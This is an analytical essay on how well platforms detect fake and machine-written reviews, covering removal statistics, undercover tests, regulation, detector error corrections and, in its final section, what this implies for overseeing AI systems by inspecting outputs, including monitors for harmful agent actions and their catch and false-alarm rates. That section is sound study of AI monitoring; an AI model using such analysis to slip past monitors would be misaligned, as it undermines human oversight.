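Google's numbers are much larger and harder to interpret. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion. The blocked or removed reviews were roughly 23% of the total, about twice Trustpilot's share, but they include every review that violated Google's policies, not only fakes. Samantaray, a product manager at Google, gives no figure for AI-written reviews and mentions the company's Gemini models only in connection with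 edits to place names.

Two firms, Reviewflowz and Cartelis, tried to measure Google's removals from outside by tracking nearly 5 million reviews in the United States and Europe over two weeks in August (Sterling, *Review Removals, SMB Misalignment, AEO a Mistake?, Local Product Inventory, ChatGPT Search*, 2026). Within seven days, 1.95% of new reviews had disappeared (Rijo, *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, 2026). Reviews that name members of staff disappeared at almost exactly the same rate as the others, although Google had introduced a rule about them in April.

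If that rate held all year, Google would remove about 20 million of a billion published reviews within a week of posting, or 7% of the 292 million. Most of the rest of the 292 million probably never appeared in public, though Google may have removed some of them later. An outsider watching the site therefore sees only a small part of what the filter does and cannot tell whether the reviews that disappeared were fake.

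The available figures for Amazon, and for Google in 2024, are second-hand. Times Commerce's *The Trust Paradox* reports that in 2024 Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews and Google removed 240 million policy-violating ones. If the Google figure is right, Google's removals grew by about 22% in 2025, far less than Trustpilot's. Amazon's figure can't be converted into a rate without the number of reviews submitted.

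### What a removal count leaves out

The number of fakes a platform removes is the number submitted multiplied by the catch rate. Trustpilot's removals could have risen from 4.5 million to 7.8 million in very different ways. The table gives three invented histories, all of which assume that every removed review was fake:

| What happened | Fakes submitted, 2024 to 2025 | Catch rate | Fakes missed |
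|---|---|---|---|
| Detection improved | 9 million, unchanged | 50% to 87% | 4.5 million to 1.2 million |
| Fraud increased | 9 million to 15.6 million | 50%, unchanged | 4.5 million to 7.8 million |
| Fraud increased and detection got worse | 6 million to 15.6 million | 75% to 50% | 1.5 million to 7.8 million |

A platform would issue the same press release in each history, even though readers would see about a quarter as many fake reviews in the first and five times as many in the third.

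Platforms' counts of fake reviews removed also include honest reviews removed by mistake. If 5% of Trustpilot's removals in 2025 were mistakes, it removed 390,000 honest reviews and counted them as fakes. A platform could increase its removals by lowering its threshold for treating a review as fake, and it could raise the automated share of removals to 100% by ending human investigations.

A platform could estimate how many fakes it missed by investigating a random sample of published reviews or by having testers submit a known number of fakes. Outside investigators have tried something close to the second method.

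### Undercover purchases

In January 2021 Which?, a British consumer organisation, created a Google listing for a fake business called Five Star Reviews and paid a broker £108 for 20 reviews, or £5.40 each, as Verdict reports. Its researchers could choose how many five-star reviews arrived per day. Walsh (2021) adds that Which? found nearly 50 real listings with manipulated ratings by tracing the fake reviewers, including listings for a stockbroker and a dental surgery.

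The next year Which? invented another company, Gold Lion Labs, and hired a broker called Xealme, which offered reviews on three platforms. The broker claimed to have produced nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers. Walsh, in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, describes what happened:

| Platform | What appeared | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Five-star reviews, 11 of them in one day | Facebook removed 18 of 29 reported reviewer profiles at first and the other 11 more than a month later |
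| Google | 19 reviews within a week | Google removed reviews from a law firm that Which? had also reported |
| Trustpilot | 19 five-star reviews within three weeks | Trustpilot removed suspected fakes from linked businesses and sent the broker a cease-and-desist letter |

An invented company reached a score of 4.6 on Trustpilot, against a category average of 3.6. Two of its five-star reviews contained the same message in French, stating that the company and its reviews were fake. A detector of machine-written text would not have helped, because the problem was that nobody had acted on this explicit message.

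The links between accounts were just as visible. Which? found that the same 19 Facebook profiles had reviewed 168 businesses, and every reviewer of Gold Lion Labs had also given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. After Which? reported its findings, a mobile mechanic in west London whose page used the same network gained nearly 30 more reviews.

One of the Trustpilot reviewers had also praised a business that already carried a warning for misleading behaviour. That business still had a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had reviewed nothing else. Which? reported that Trustpilot later added a more severe warning and the score fell to 4.3.

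These tests show that a buyer could get fake reviews past all three platforms cheaply and quickly. They do not show what share of fake reviews the platforms blocked, because Which? saw only the ones that appeared. Getting 19 reviews onto Google would be a 95% success rate if the broker made 20 attempts, but only 19% if it made 100. Which? would have needed the broker's records to know how many attempts it made.

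The tests also predate ChatGPT, and Trustpilot now removes a much larger share of the reviews it receives. More recent evidence is patchier. In July, Foran (2026) reported in *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews* that a Toronto window company had fake reviews under the names of film stars. This suggests that crude fakes still get through, but one case can't show how often. Repeating the 2022 test with AI-written reviews and recording every attempt would be cheap and far more informative.

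In an October 2026 report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne argues that brokers have kept up with detection by developing better ways around it, and that warning consumers does little good. She asks whether platforms have a financial interest in letting fake reviews persist. Canada's Competition Bureau was still investigating the same question about Amazon in October and had made no finding against the company.

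Amazon plausibly has a motive to neglect fake reviews, since well-reviewed products sell and it takes a commission. But a platform also loses customers who stop trusting its ratings, and a high rate of missed fakes could result as easily from the difficulty of detection as from neglect. Osborne recommends that the law require platforms to detect and report fake reviews. To help settle whether neglect or difficulty is the cause, those reports would need to include an independently measured catch rate rather than just more removals.

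### Penalties for buyers and duties for platforms

Regulators can raise the price of a fake review without detecting it from its text. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews mostly targeted businesses that buy praise for themselves. The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat* (2025) reports penalties of more than $53,000 per occurrence. In the earlier example, a fake review on Amazon cost the seller $9. A one in 5,000 chance of a $53,000 penalty would add an expected $10.60, more than doubling the price.

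The actual chance is unknown, and it must be much lower for a seller outside the reach of American courts. Regulation alone will probably not be enough, according to UCLA Anderson Review, partly because shoppers have become suspicious of ratings in general. The FTC still pursues cases involving reviews. In October 2026, a federal court halted a digital forensics company that the FTC had accused of deceptive reviews, among other things, according to Newsroom America.

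The rule places no new duties on platforms, which have broad legal protection in the United States for what their users post. Trustpilot's chief executive welcomed it in *Here's why we support the FTC's crackdown on fake consumer reviews* (Blair, 2024). Trustpilot benefits if fewer businesses buy fakes, and it has no new obligations under the rule. The rule also does little for businesses under attack. The Star describes extortionists who post one-star reviews and demand money to remove them. In April 2026 Google announced systems to catch these scams, and said that after a sudden spike in reviews it would remove the fakes, pause new reviews of the business and display a notice explaining why.

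In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 made posting or commissioning fake reviews automatically illegal from April 2025. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, but the law does not specify what share of them they must catch. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*.

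The CMA has used gentler methods so far:

- In 2025 Google and Amazon signed undertakings after investigations under the older law. Google promised better processes for tackling fake reviews and sanctions for businesses that benefit from them.
- The CMA checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that 90% of these firms made changes.
- In March 2026 it opened its first five review cases under the new act, against Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists.

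The 90% is an encouraging sign of compliance, but a firm can rewrite its policy without catching more fakes. The five cases concern how businesses obtain, moderate and display reviews and calculate star ratings, and the CMA says it has not concluded that any of the businesses broke the law. All five cases were still open on October 14, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). By then the CMA had settled seven of its first eight cases about online pricing, which are probably easier to prove because the misleading price is visible on the page.

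Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, Business Quarter reports. Trustpilot disputed the findings and said it would appeal. The fine is small relative to the scale of the problem, at about half a euro for each fake review that Trustpilot removed in 2025.

### Brokers and writing tools

One broker can supply hundreds of businesses, so shutting it down should be more effective than removing its reviews one at a time. Amazon has been trying to shut down brokers for years. It told Which? that in one year it had closed some of the largest and sued more than 10,000 Facebook group administrators. Amazon also shares information with Trustpilot, Tripadvisor, Booking.com and others through the Coalition for Trusted Reviews, founded in 2023.

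Brokers can reopen or change what they sell. Xealme dropped Trustpilot from its services after the cease-and-desist letter, which protected Trustpilot but may have moved the trade elsewhere. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Claimed to Shut Down Fake Review Brokers But They Didn’t*, a post on a blog for online sellers, describes visiting a broker that Amazon had said was closed. This is weak evidence because it concerns one broker and the blog's readers compete with sellers who buy reviews.

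In 2024 the FTC also accused Rytr, an AI writing service with a feature for generating reviews, of giving its customers the means to deceive shoppers. A settlement barred the company from offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal probably made little difference to the supply of fake reviews, because any general chatbot can write one. But it suggests that American regulators will pursue the people who post and buy fake reviews rather than the companies whose models write them.

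The clearest public account of a broker using generative AI comes from Singapore. On September 30, 2026, the country's competition regulator announced action against the owner of the company Reputifly, who had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral directors, hair studios and restaurants. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), packages cost between $139 and $219. A dashboard used details from each client's genuine reviews to generate fake ones, which the client could edit. The owner then paid people recruited on Telegram to post them.

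The operation is consistent with the costs described earlier, since the broker still had to pay people with accounts. The business began in 2023 or earlier, about three years or more before the regulator announced its case.

The broker also promised to replace any reviews that a platform removed, up to 30% of the number purchased. He presumably expected most of his reviews to survive, or at least wanted clients to believe they would. If platforms had been removing nine in ten, the guarantee would have left most clients with very few reviews, and he would have struggled to get repeat business. This evidence is indirect and comes from a salesman, but little other evidence exists on how a working broker's AI-written reviews fared against a real filter.

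Forty-five of the businesses admitted buying reviews. They agreed to stop buying them, publish apologies for six months, find and remove the fake reviews, and report their progress to the regulator. Two others refused the regulator's terms and remain under investigation. A second phase will cover the rest of the clients.

The removal orders could be more useful to researchers than the apologies, because they should produce a list of reviews known to be fake from the buyers' own admissions, regardless of whether a detector flagged them. A platform could compare that list with its own records, including the reviews it blocked before publication, to calculate how many it caught and how long the others stayed up.

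## Field measurements of what gets past the filters

Admissions like those in Singapore cover a tiny part of the market. For nearly all live reviews, nobody knows for certain which are fake or machine-written, so an outsider can't count what a filter has missed. Researchers have tried two other methods. One is to look for changes in published reviews when language models suddenly become cheaper or better. The other is to run a detector over published reviews and correct the result for the detector's errors.

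### Trustpilot ratings around OpenAI's announcements

Lerman and colleagues used ten OpenAI announcements from 2023 and 2024 as natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others, much as an experimenter would. Four were price cuts, four were new models, and two were both. From 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews, they took the 2.8 million posted in the seven days before and after each announcement, excluding the day itself. These reviews cover about 72,000 companies.

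Ratings can change in any given week for reasons unrelated to AI. Lerman and colleagues therefore compared unverified reviews, about 40% of the total, with verified ones, on the assumption that forgers would find it much harder to post verified reviews in bulk. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. The starting ratings in the table are illustrative, but the changes are the ones Lerman and colleagues estimated:

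| | Seven days before | Seven days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified reviews | 3.1600 stars | 3.1474 stars | −0.0126 |
| Verified reviews | 4.2000 stars | 4.2045 stars | +0.0045 |
| Difference | −1.0400 | −1.0571 | −0.0171 |

The verified reviews are used to estimate how the unverified ones would have changed without the announcement. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Lerman and colleagues found no significant sign that the groups' ratings were drifting apart in the seven days before the announcements. They also compared each company with itself, so the result doesn't depend on which companies got more reviews.

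After an announcement, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified reviews. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46. The dip was deepest three to five days after the announcement and then faded. New models accounted for most of it:

| Announcement | Dates | Average rating | One-star share | Five-star share |
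|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model only | 4 | −0.032 | +0.70 points | −0.86 points |
| Price cut only | 4 | −0.005 | −0.02 points | −0.16 points |
| Both | 2 | −0.011 | +0.20 points | −0.34 points |
| All | 10 | −0.017 | +0.34 points | −0.46 points |

Only the results in the first and last rows are statistically significant. Price cuts had little effect, which is unsurprising because the text of a fake review already cost almost nothing compared with the account that posts it.

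The effect is small. If it applied equally to every review, it would mean about 1,900 extra one-star reviews among the roughly 560,000 unverified ones posted in the ten weeks after the announcements.

### How much ten dates can show

The calculation treats each company as a separate source of evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A sitewide event, such as a change to Trustpilot's filter, would affect unverified reviews of thousands of companies in the same week. The number of independent observations is therefore closer to ten than to 72,000.

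Lerman and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each date. The rating change was negative on eight of the ten dates, including all four that involved only a new model. A stricter test, which treats the ten estimates as ten equal observations, gives an average fall of 0.014 stars with a margin of error of about 0.013, a range that barely excludes zero.

The pattern across the four new models is harder to explain. A fall of 0.039 stars followed the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which was better than its predecessor and half the price. The fall after GPT-4o mini came out in July was only 0.012 stars, with almost no change in the share of one-star reviews, even though the model cost a small fraction as much as GPT-4o and should have interested forgers at least as much. The clearest statistical evidence followed the September release of o1-mini, a reasoning model whose output cost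 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini's. The estimated fall was again about 0.036 stars after the December release of a version of GPT-4o mini for live conversation, which offered little to someone writing short reviews.

The week after the December release also ended on Christmas Day, so late parcels could have led to angry reviews unrelated to AI. After new models came out, days on which a company received between 20 and 99 unverified reviews also became slightly more common relative to verified ones. Lerman and colleagues interpret this as a sign of coordinated posting. But about three quarters of the increase came from the December date, and shops may have sent fewer invitations to leave verified reviews during the holiday.

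Repeating the calculation for several hundred randomly chosen dates would show how often changes of this size occur when OpenAI announces nothing.

### Are businesses attacking their rivals?

Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses are using better models to attack competitors. They argue that a detailed, believable complaint is harder to invent than generic praise, so a better model helps a forger more with complaints. Among companies with at least 50 reviews, ratings also fell most for those with the fewest reviews and those with the most. A few bad reviews can seriously damage a small company's average, and a large company has many customers for a rival to win.

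A change in filtering could produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose that 1,000 unverified reviews include 400 with one star and 500 with five:

| What happens | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Attackers add six one-star reviews | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| The filter removes eight more five-star reviews | 40.3% | 49.6% |

If a new model led businesses to post more praise for themselves, and Trustpilot responded by removing more five-star reviews, including some honest ones, the remaining reviews would look more negative. This explanation fits the estimates slightly better than added one-star reviews alone, which can't lower the five-star share by more than they raise the one-star share. The five-star share fell by an estimated 0.46 points and the one-star share rose by 0.34, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

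Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out filtering, because their data contain only the reviews that Trustpilot left up. They consider it less likely because a site-wide change in filtering should not affect mainly the smallest and largest companies, or come and go within a few days. This is a fair argument against a uniform change, but it is weaker against a filter that looks for bursts of reviews, because that filter would act on some companies and not others.

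Honest customers who use chatbots are another possible explanation. A complaint takes more effort to write than "great service", so an unhappy customer has more reason to ask a chatbot for help. New models attract publicity and often reach ordinary chatbot users, whereas a price cut for developers does neither. Honest complaints written with chatbots could therefore also rise after new releases but not after price cuts.

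Verified reviews are also an imperfect comparison group, because some verified reviewers use AI and sellers can pay people to make real purchases. If AI affected both groups equally, subtracting one group's change from the other's would hide the effect. Verified ratings barely changed after the announcements, so this problem probably didn't produce the result, but it could have made the estimate too small.

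Total review volume, length and similarity of wording showed no reliable change, but the measurements were too imprecise to rule out a wave of machine-written attacks. In the example above, the attackers increase the number of reviews by only 0.6%, while the estimate for volume could easily have missed a rise of 4%. So few extra reviews would hardly affect average length or similarity either.

Lerman and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on AI activity because it covers only short-term responses to OpenAI's announcements and only reviews that survived the filter. That is right if machine-written fakes caused the change, but if filtering or honest complaints caused it, there may have been no fakes behind it. The study is reasonable evidence that unverified reviews became slightly more negative after new models appeared, but much weaker evidence that rivals were responsible.

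### Correcting a detector's count

Running a detector over published reviews seems more direct, but the share it flags is not the share that is machine-written. If *p* is the true share, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the detector flags *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all reviews. Rearranging this gives:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose that a detector flags 5% of a site's reviews:

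| | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 27% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate 1% | 4.5% machine-written | 15.4% machine-written |
| False alarm rate 3% | 2.3% machine-written | 8.3% machine-written |

The same 5% can therefore correspond to very different true shares. If the catch rate has fallen to 27% because forgers have moved to a model like GPT-5, a site that still assumes a 90% catch rate will report less than a third of the true share.

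### Estimates for Yelp and Amazon

In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) ran the commercial detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products. Both collections include reviews from before ChatGPT's release, which give a false alarm rate for each site.

On Yelp, the share of reviews flagged as machine-written rose from about 1.5% to a peak of 3.5% in early 2023, then settled at 2.3% to 2.5% in the summer. On Amazon, it doubled from about 3% to 6%. Human writing can change, but probably not this much within a few months, so most of the increase likely comes from machine-written reviews.

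Readers' votes support this. After ChatGPT's release, Yelp reviewers received fewer "useful" votes when more of their reviews were flagged. Flagged reviews from before the release did not receive fewer votes. If the additional flags had been the same kind of false alarms as before, the votes should not have changed.

The largest recent sample comes from Pangram, a company that sells a detector. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Spero (2025) reported that his company's detector flagged 909 of about 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products, or 3%. Pangram benefits if people worry about AI-written reviews, and the post ends by recommending its product. But correcting for the error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured independently on Amazon reviews still gives a share of about 2.6%.

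The next table applies the correction to all three samples. ZeroGPT's catch rate on these reviews is unknown, so the last two columns give a favourable and an unfavourable case.

| Sample | Flagged | False alarm rate | True share if catch rate is 90% | True share if catch rate is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurants, summer 2023 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Amazon cameras, 2023 | 6% | 3% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
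| Amazon best-sellers, July 2025 | 3% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 9.4% |

The unfavourable case is unlikely for the last row, given the independent test. The two Amazon rows don't show a trend, because the detectors and products differ. Both samples consist of the reviews that Amazon displays first, so they are a good guide to what shoppers read but a poor guide to all of Amazon's reviews. Spero had already told ABC News in 2024 that some AI-generated reviews rose to the top of Amazon's results.

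These estimates leave out most short reviews. ZeroGPT could not score 23.3% of the Yelp reviews because they contained too little text. If language models write fewer very short reviews than people do, the machine-written share for the whole site would be lower than the estimate.

McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common with AI* (2025) cites a study that judged more than 10 million of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services, or about 14%, to be fake. That share is much higher than the estimates for machine-written reviews, but it doesn't conflict with them because it includes fakes written by people.

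### How many of the flagged reviews are fake?

The US federal rule applies to fake reviews, not to honest ones drafted with a chatbot, so Spero's description of AI-generated reviews as illegal in the United States is too broad. Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge appeared on 93% of the reviews that Pangram flagged. Many of these could be from honest customers, but they could also be from people whom sellers reimbursed. Nearly all the sellers that He and colleagues observed reimbursed their reviewers.

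Star ratings allow a rough estimate of how many flagged reviews are fake. Among the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human ones. If honest customers who use AI give five stars as often as everyone else, and every fake gives five stars, then about 37% of the flagged reviews, or roughly 1% of the whole sample, would be fake. Under the same assumptions, 14% of flagged reviews would give one star, but 10% did, so the assumptions can't be exactly right. Happy customers may also be more likely to use AI, in which case even fewer of the reviews would be fake.

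This evidence suggests the opposite of what happened on Trustpilot, where unverified reviews became more negative. Knight and colleagues found neither pattern in 2023, when flagged reviews on both Yelp and Amazon had much the same spread of ratings as other reviews. The sites may really differ, since attacking a rival is cheaper on Trustpilot, which accepts reviews without a confirmed purchase. But the measurements also differ, because Spero counted the reviews on display at one time and Lerman and colleagues looked for changes within a week.

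### Allowing for a detector that drifts

The most careful attempt to correct for changing error rates concerns web pages in general. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimated that 23.6% of the pages online in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI. Pangram developed the study's main detector, which is free to download, and gave the team research credits, but did not direct the work.

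A detector set to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from that period that mixed English with another language. These were almost certainly errors, because Pangram's newer commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. A review site that relied on a detector's advertised false alarm rate could likewise flag more human-written reviews than it expected. If 3% of its reviews were machine-written, the error could be larger than that share.

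The catch rate was harder to measure because no collection of live pages comes with reliable labels. Visokay and colleagues used public test collections and left out the texts the detector had trained on. Leaving them out lowered the detector's measured catch rate on fully machine-written English text from 90% to about 73%. Keeping them would have made the final estimate about a fifth too low.

They then had to decide how far both rates might have changed since 2021, and the answer depends heavily on that decision:

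| Assumption about the error rates | Estimated share of pages in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| They never changed | 27.7% |
| They changed once, after 2021 | 23.6% |
| They could keep changing (small pilot) | 9% to 22% |

The first assumption fitted the data much worse than the second. The third had a more basic problem, because a rise in flagged pages can come from either more machine-written pages or more false alarms, and the flags alone cannot distinguish the two. Visokay and colleagues chose a single change and say their estimate depends on it.

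If detectors fail suddenly at particular model releases, as Nakajima and Mizuno found, the assumption that this detector's catch rate changed only once is doubtful. If the rate fell again when GPT-5 appeared, the true share of AI text is probably higher than 23.6%. A review platform could reduce this uncertainty by testing its detector on each new model, but it would still have to guess which models its forgers use.

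The 23.6% figure does not measure individual reviews. Visokay and colleagues scored a page that listed many reviews as one document, and they excluded pages with less than 500 characters of text, about 80 words.

### What the two approaches leave unmeasured

Both approaches suggest that some machine-written reviews get past the filters. The detector studies provide the stronger evidence, and their most plausible estimates put machine-written reviews at about 1% to 3.5% of those they could score. If the Trustpilot result reflects AI at all, it involves well under 1% of unverified reviews in the weeks after an announcement, on top of any machine-written reviews already there. Neither approach supports the idea that machine-written fakes had overwhelmed these sites by mid-2025.

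Neither approach can measure a filter's catch rate, because both examine only the reviews it let through. NewsIreland.EU reported that Trustpilot removed 7.8 million of the 70 million reviews it received in 2025. Suppose that 3% of the remaining 62.2 million, or about 1.9 million, were machine-written fakes. The filter would then have caught 81% of such fakes if all the removed reviews were machine-written fakes too, but 29% if only a tenth were. Trustpilot could narrow this range by running a detector on a sample of the reviews it removed, but outsiders do not have those reviews.

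The figures are also getting old. The Trustpilot data end in December 2024, and the latest Amazon sample dates from July 2025, a month before GPT-5 caused one of the two sharpest drops in detection. Scoring 30,000 reviews to repeat the Amazon measurement would cost about $50 at the price Jabarian and Imas paid. The reviews would also have to be collected and the detector checked against current models.

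## What the case shows about overseeing AI by inspecting its outputs

Detection-based oversight means controlling what AI systems do by inspecting their outputs and acting on the bad ones. Review platforms practise a simple form of it, and email providers, academic conferences and AI companies do much the same with other kinds of output. The review platforms' difficulties could be a warning to the others, but only if the same causes apply to them.

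### The argument from reviews

As an argument, the warning has four steps:

1. Review platforms have money, data and a strong motive to find fake reviews.
2. Even so, they cannot reliably detect machine-written fakes from the text.
3. Anyone who oversees an AI system by inspecting its outputs is in much the same position as a platform.
4. Such oversight will therefore fall behind as models improve.

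Platforms have the money and the data, but their motives are mixed because fake praise also sells products. A more determined platform might therefore do better.

Platforms can fail to detect fake reviews from their text for two different reasons. Classifiers sometimes fail on reviews from a new model, which retraining usually fixes. But retraining cannot help when a forger and an honest customer post nearly the same words from the same chatbot.

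The third step is the weakest, because overseers differ greatly in what they know and what they can do about it.

### Where an overseer's position differs

The table compares a review platform with a conference that screens papers and an AI company that monitors its own model.

| | Review platform | Conference | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it know which model produced the output? | No | No, unless the authors say | Yes |
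| What can it see besides the output? | Accounts, devices, purchases | Authors' declarations, other submissions, drafts on request | Prompts, reasoning, actions, logs |
| Can an adversary try again cheaply? | Yes, if accounts are cheap | Less easily, because authors use their names | A user can, by rephrasing a request |
| What does a false alarm cost? | An honest review | A paper, and perhaps a reputation | Often only a delay and a second check |
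| Can it judge many outputs together? | Only if it can link the accounts | Sometimes, for authors with several papers | Yes, because they come from one model |
| What is it looking for? | Dishonesty | Machine writing, if the rules forbid it | Harmful or unwanted behaviour |

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which is about academic publishing, argues that benchmarks for text detectors rarely specify the evidence available at the time of a decision or the consequences of a mistake.

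Developers have a large advantage over review platforms because they can judge a model's outputs together. Suppose that a model does something harmful in one output out of 10,000, and that an inspector recognises the harm only half the time. Inspecting 50,000 outputs gives a 92% chance of catching it at least once. The developer can then change the model for every user, whereas a platform that catches a fake review removes only that review. This advantage helps little, however, if the first harmful output does serious damage.

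The developer is at a disadvantage because serious misbehaviour may be much rarer than fake reviews. If a company's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) take a million actions a day and ten are harmful, a monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate will flag nine harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A second monitor with the same error rates could check the flagged actions and narrow them to about eight harmful and 100 harmless ones, which people could check by hand. But that works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, which is more likely if they look at different evidence.

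### Email spam

Email is the most encouraging comparison, because providers have fought spam for decades and most inboxes are still usable. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defences by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, calls the effort a success story for machine learning. The system it describes always considered a message's sender as well as its content. It counted how much spam and legitimate mail came from each network address and domain, and used the counts to give each sender a reputation. Messages from senders with very low reputations went straight to spam.

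Google also adopted authentication, which lets the receiving service check that a message comes from the domain it names. Spammers responded by opening thousands of accounts with reputable free email services, whose mail passes the check. During a concentrated campaign, the source and content of the spam could change every hour.

Kumaran (2023), a product manager at Google, reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that by October 2023 Gmail was stopping more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At those rates, up to about 15 million a day still got through. Kumaran also reports that unauthenticated messages fell by 75% after Gmail began to require some form of authentication in 2022.

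Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users has had to authenticate them, make it easy to unsubscribe and stay below a set rate of spam reports. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says Gmail began rejecting non-compliant mail more aggressively in November 2025. Authentication gives the reputation system a sender to judge, but the drop in unauthenticated messages doesn't directly measure spam, since spammers can authenticate too.

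Spammers have also adopted language models. A study by two universities and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote more than 51% of spam (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). Its lead author, Wei Hao, told Shein (2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers mainly used AI to evade filters and remove errors. His co-author Asaf Cidon was not worried about AI-written spam as long as it remained text, and was more concerned about cloned voices.

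Cidon's view is plausible, but the study examined only emails that Barracuda had already caught, so it cannot show whether AI-written spam gets through more often. Gmail's 99.9% figure comes from Google itself and dates from less than a year after ChatGPT's release. There is therefore much better evidence that spam filters work than that they have kept pace with language models.

Spam filters can also learn from user reports, a source of information that review platforms lack. Taylor and colleagues define spam as anything the user does not want, so a click on "Report Spam" is close to a correct label. The engineers found even these reports hard to use, because many people never click. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a poorly designed system will learn from the unreported copies that it is legitimate. Shoppers can't label reviews in the same way because they can't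 tell which ones are fake. When users can't recognise bad outputs, an overseer of AI is in a position closer to the review platform's than to the email provider's.

### Screening papers at NeurIPS

Academic conferences now face a similar problem with papers. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required people to substantially write the position papers, which argue for a view, that they submitted to its position paper track. They could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The conference then checked 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector (NeurIPS, 2026).

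Pangram splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each one that it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its text in flagged passages. In the first test, 28.2% of the papers scored 100%, and 42.7% scored at least 90%. The track's chairs worried that a few machine-written sentences could cause Pangram to flag a long passage, so they repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell to 12.7%.

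Switching to shorter passages made the test fairer to authors but weaker. Of the ten whole papers ChatGPT wrote for the chairs, all scored 100% with the longer passages, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones.

The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None required | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author with several single-author submissions, or with another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
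| At least 50% | Authors who declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for proof of human work |

NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the track, without sending them to reviewers. It lists only 77 as rejected on the score alone, but 12.7% of the submissions is about 123 papers, so the score would probably have been enough to reject some of the others too.

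Probably few of the rejected papers were entirely human-written. Pangram was tested on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, and it scored all of them below 50%. That result alone is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2%, but Nakajima and Mizuno's much larger test of the same version found almost no false alarms.

The number of machine-written papers that got through is much less clear. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram's miss rate varied greatly from model to model. Pangram also missed 45% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences, so a journal that covers both could enforce the same rule unevenly.

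Even a correct verdict may not identify the papers that a conference most wants to exclude. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, argues that outside settings such as teaching, people usually care who controlled the ideas, not who chose the words. She illustrates this with three kinds of author:

- 40% think for themselves and do much of the writing.
- 40% leave most of the thinking and writing to AI.
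- 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up.

An accurate detector flags nearly everyone in the last two groups and almost nobody in the first. Two thirds of the flagged papers then come from authors who left the thinking to AI. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing an unacceptable one, a conference should reject a paper only when the chance that it is unacceptable exceeds 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, so rejecting and passing a flagged paper are equally good choices. If authors who have AI write up their own ideas make up 25% instead, with correspondingly fewer authors writing for themselves, the share of flagged papers from authors who left the thinking to AI falls to 62%, and a flag is no longer enough to justify rejection.

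Hullman made up these proportions, but the same rule is useful for reviews. According to the rough estimate from Amazon's star ratings, 37% of flagged reviews were fake. At that rate, a shop would be right to remove every flagged review only if leaving up a fake were at least 1.7 times as bad as removing an honest review.

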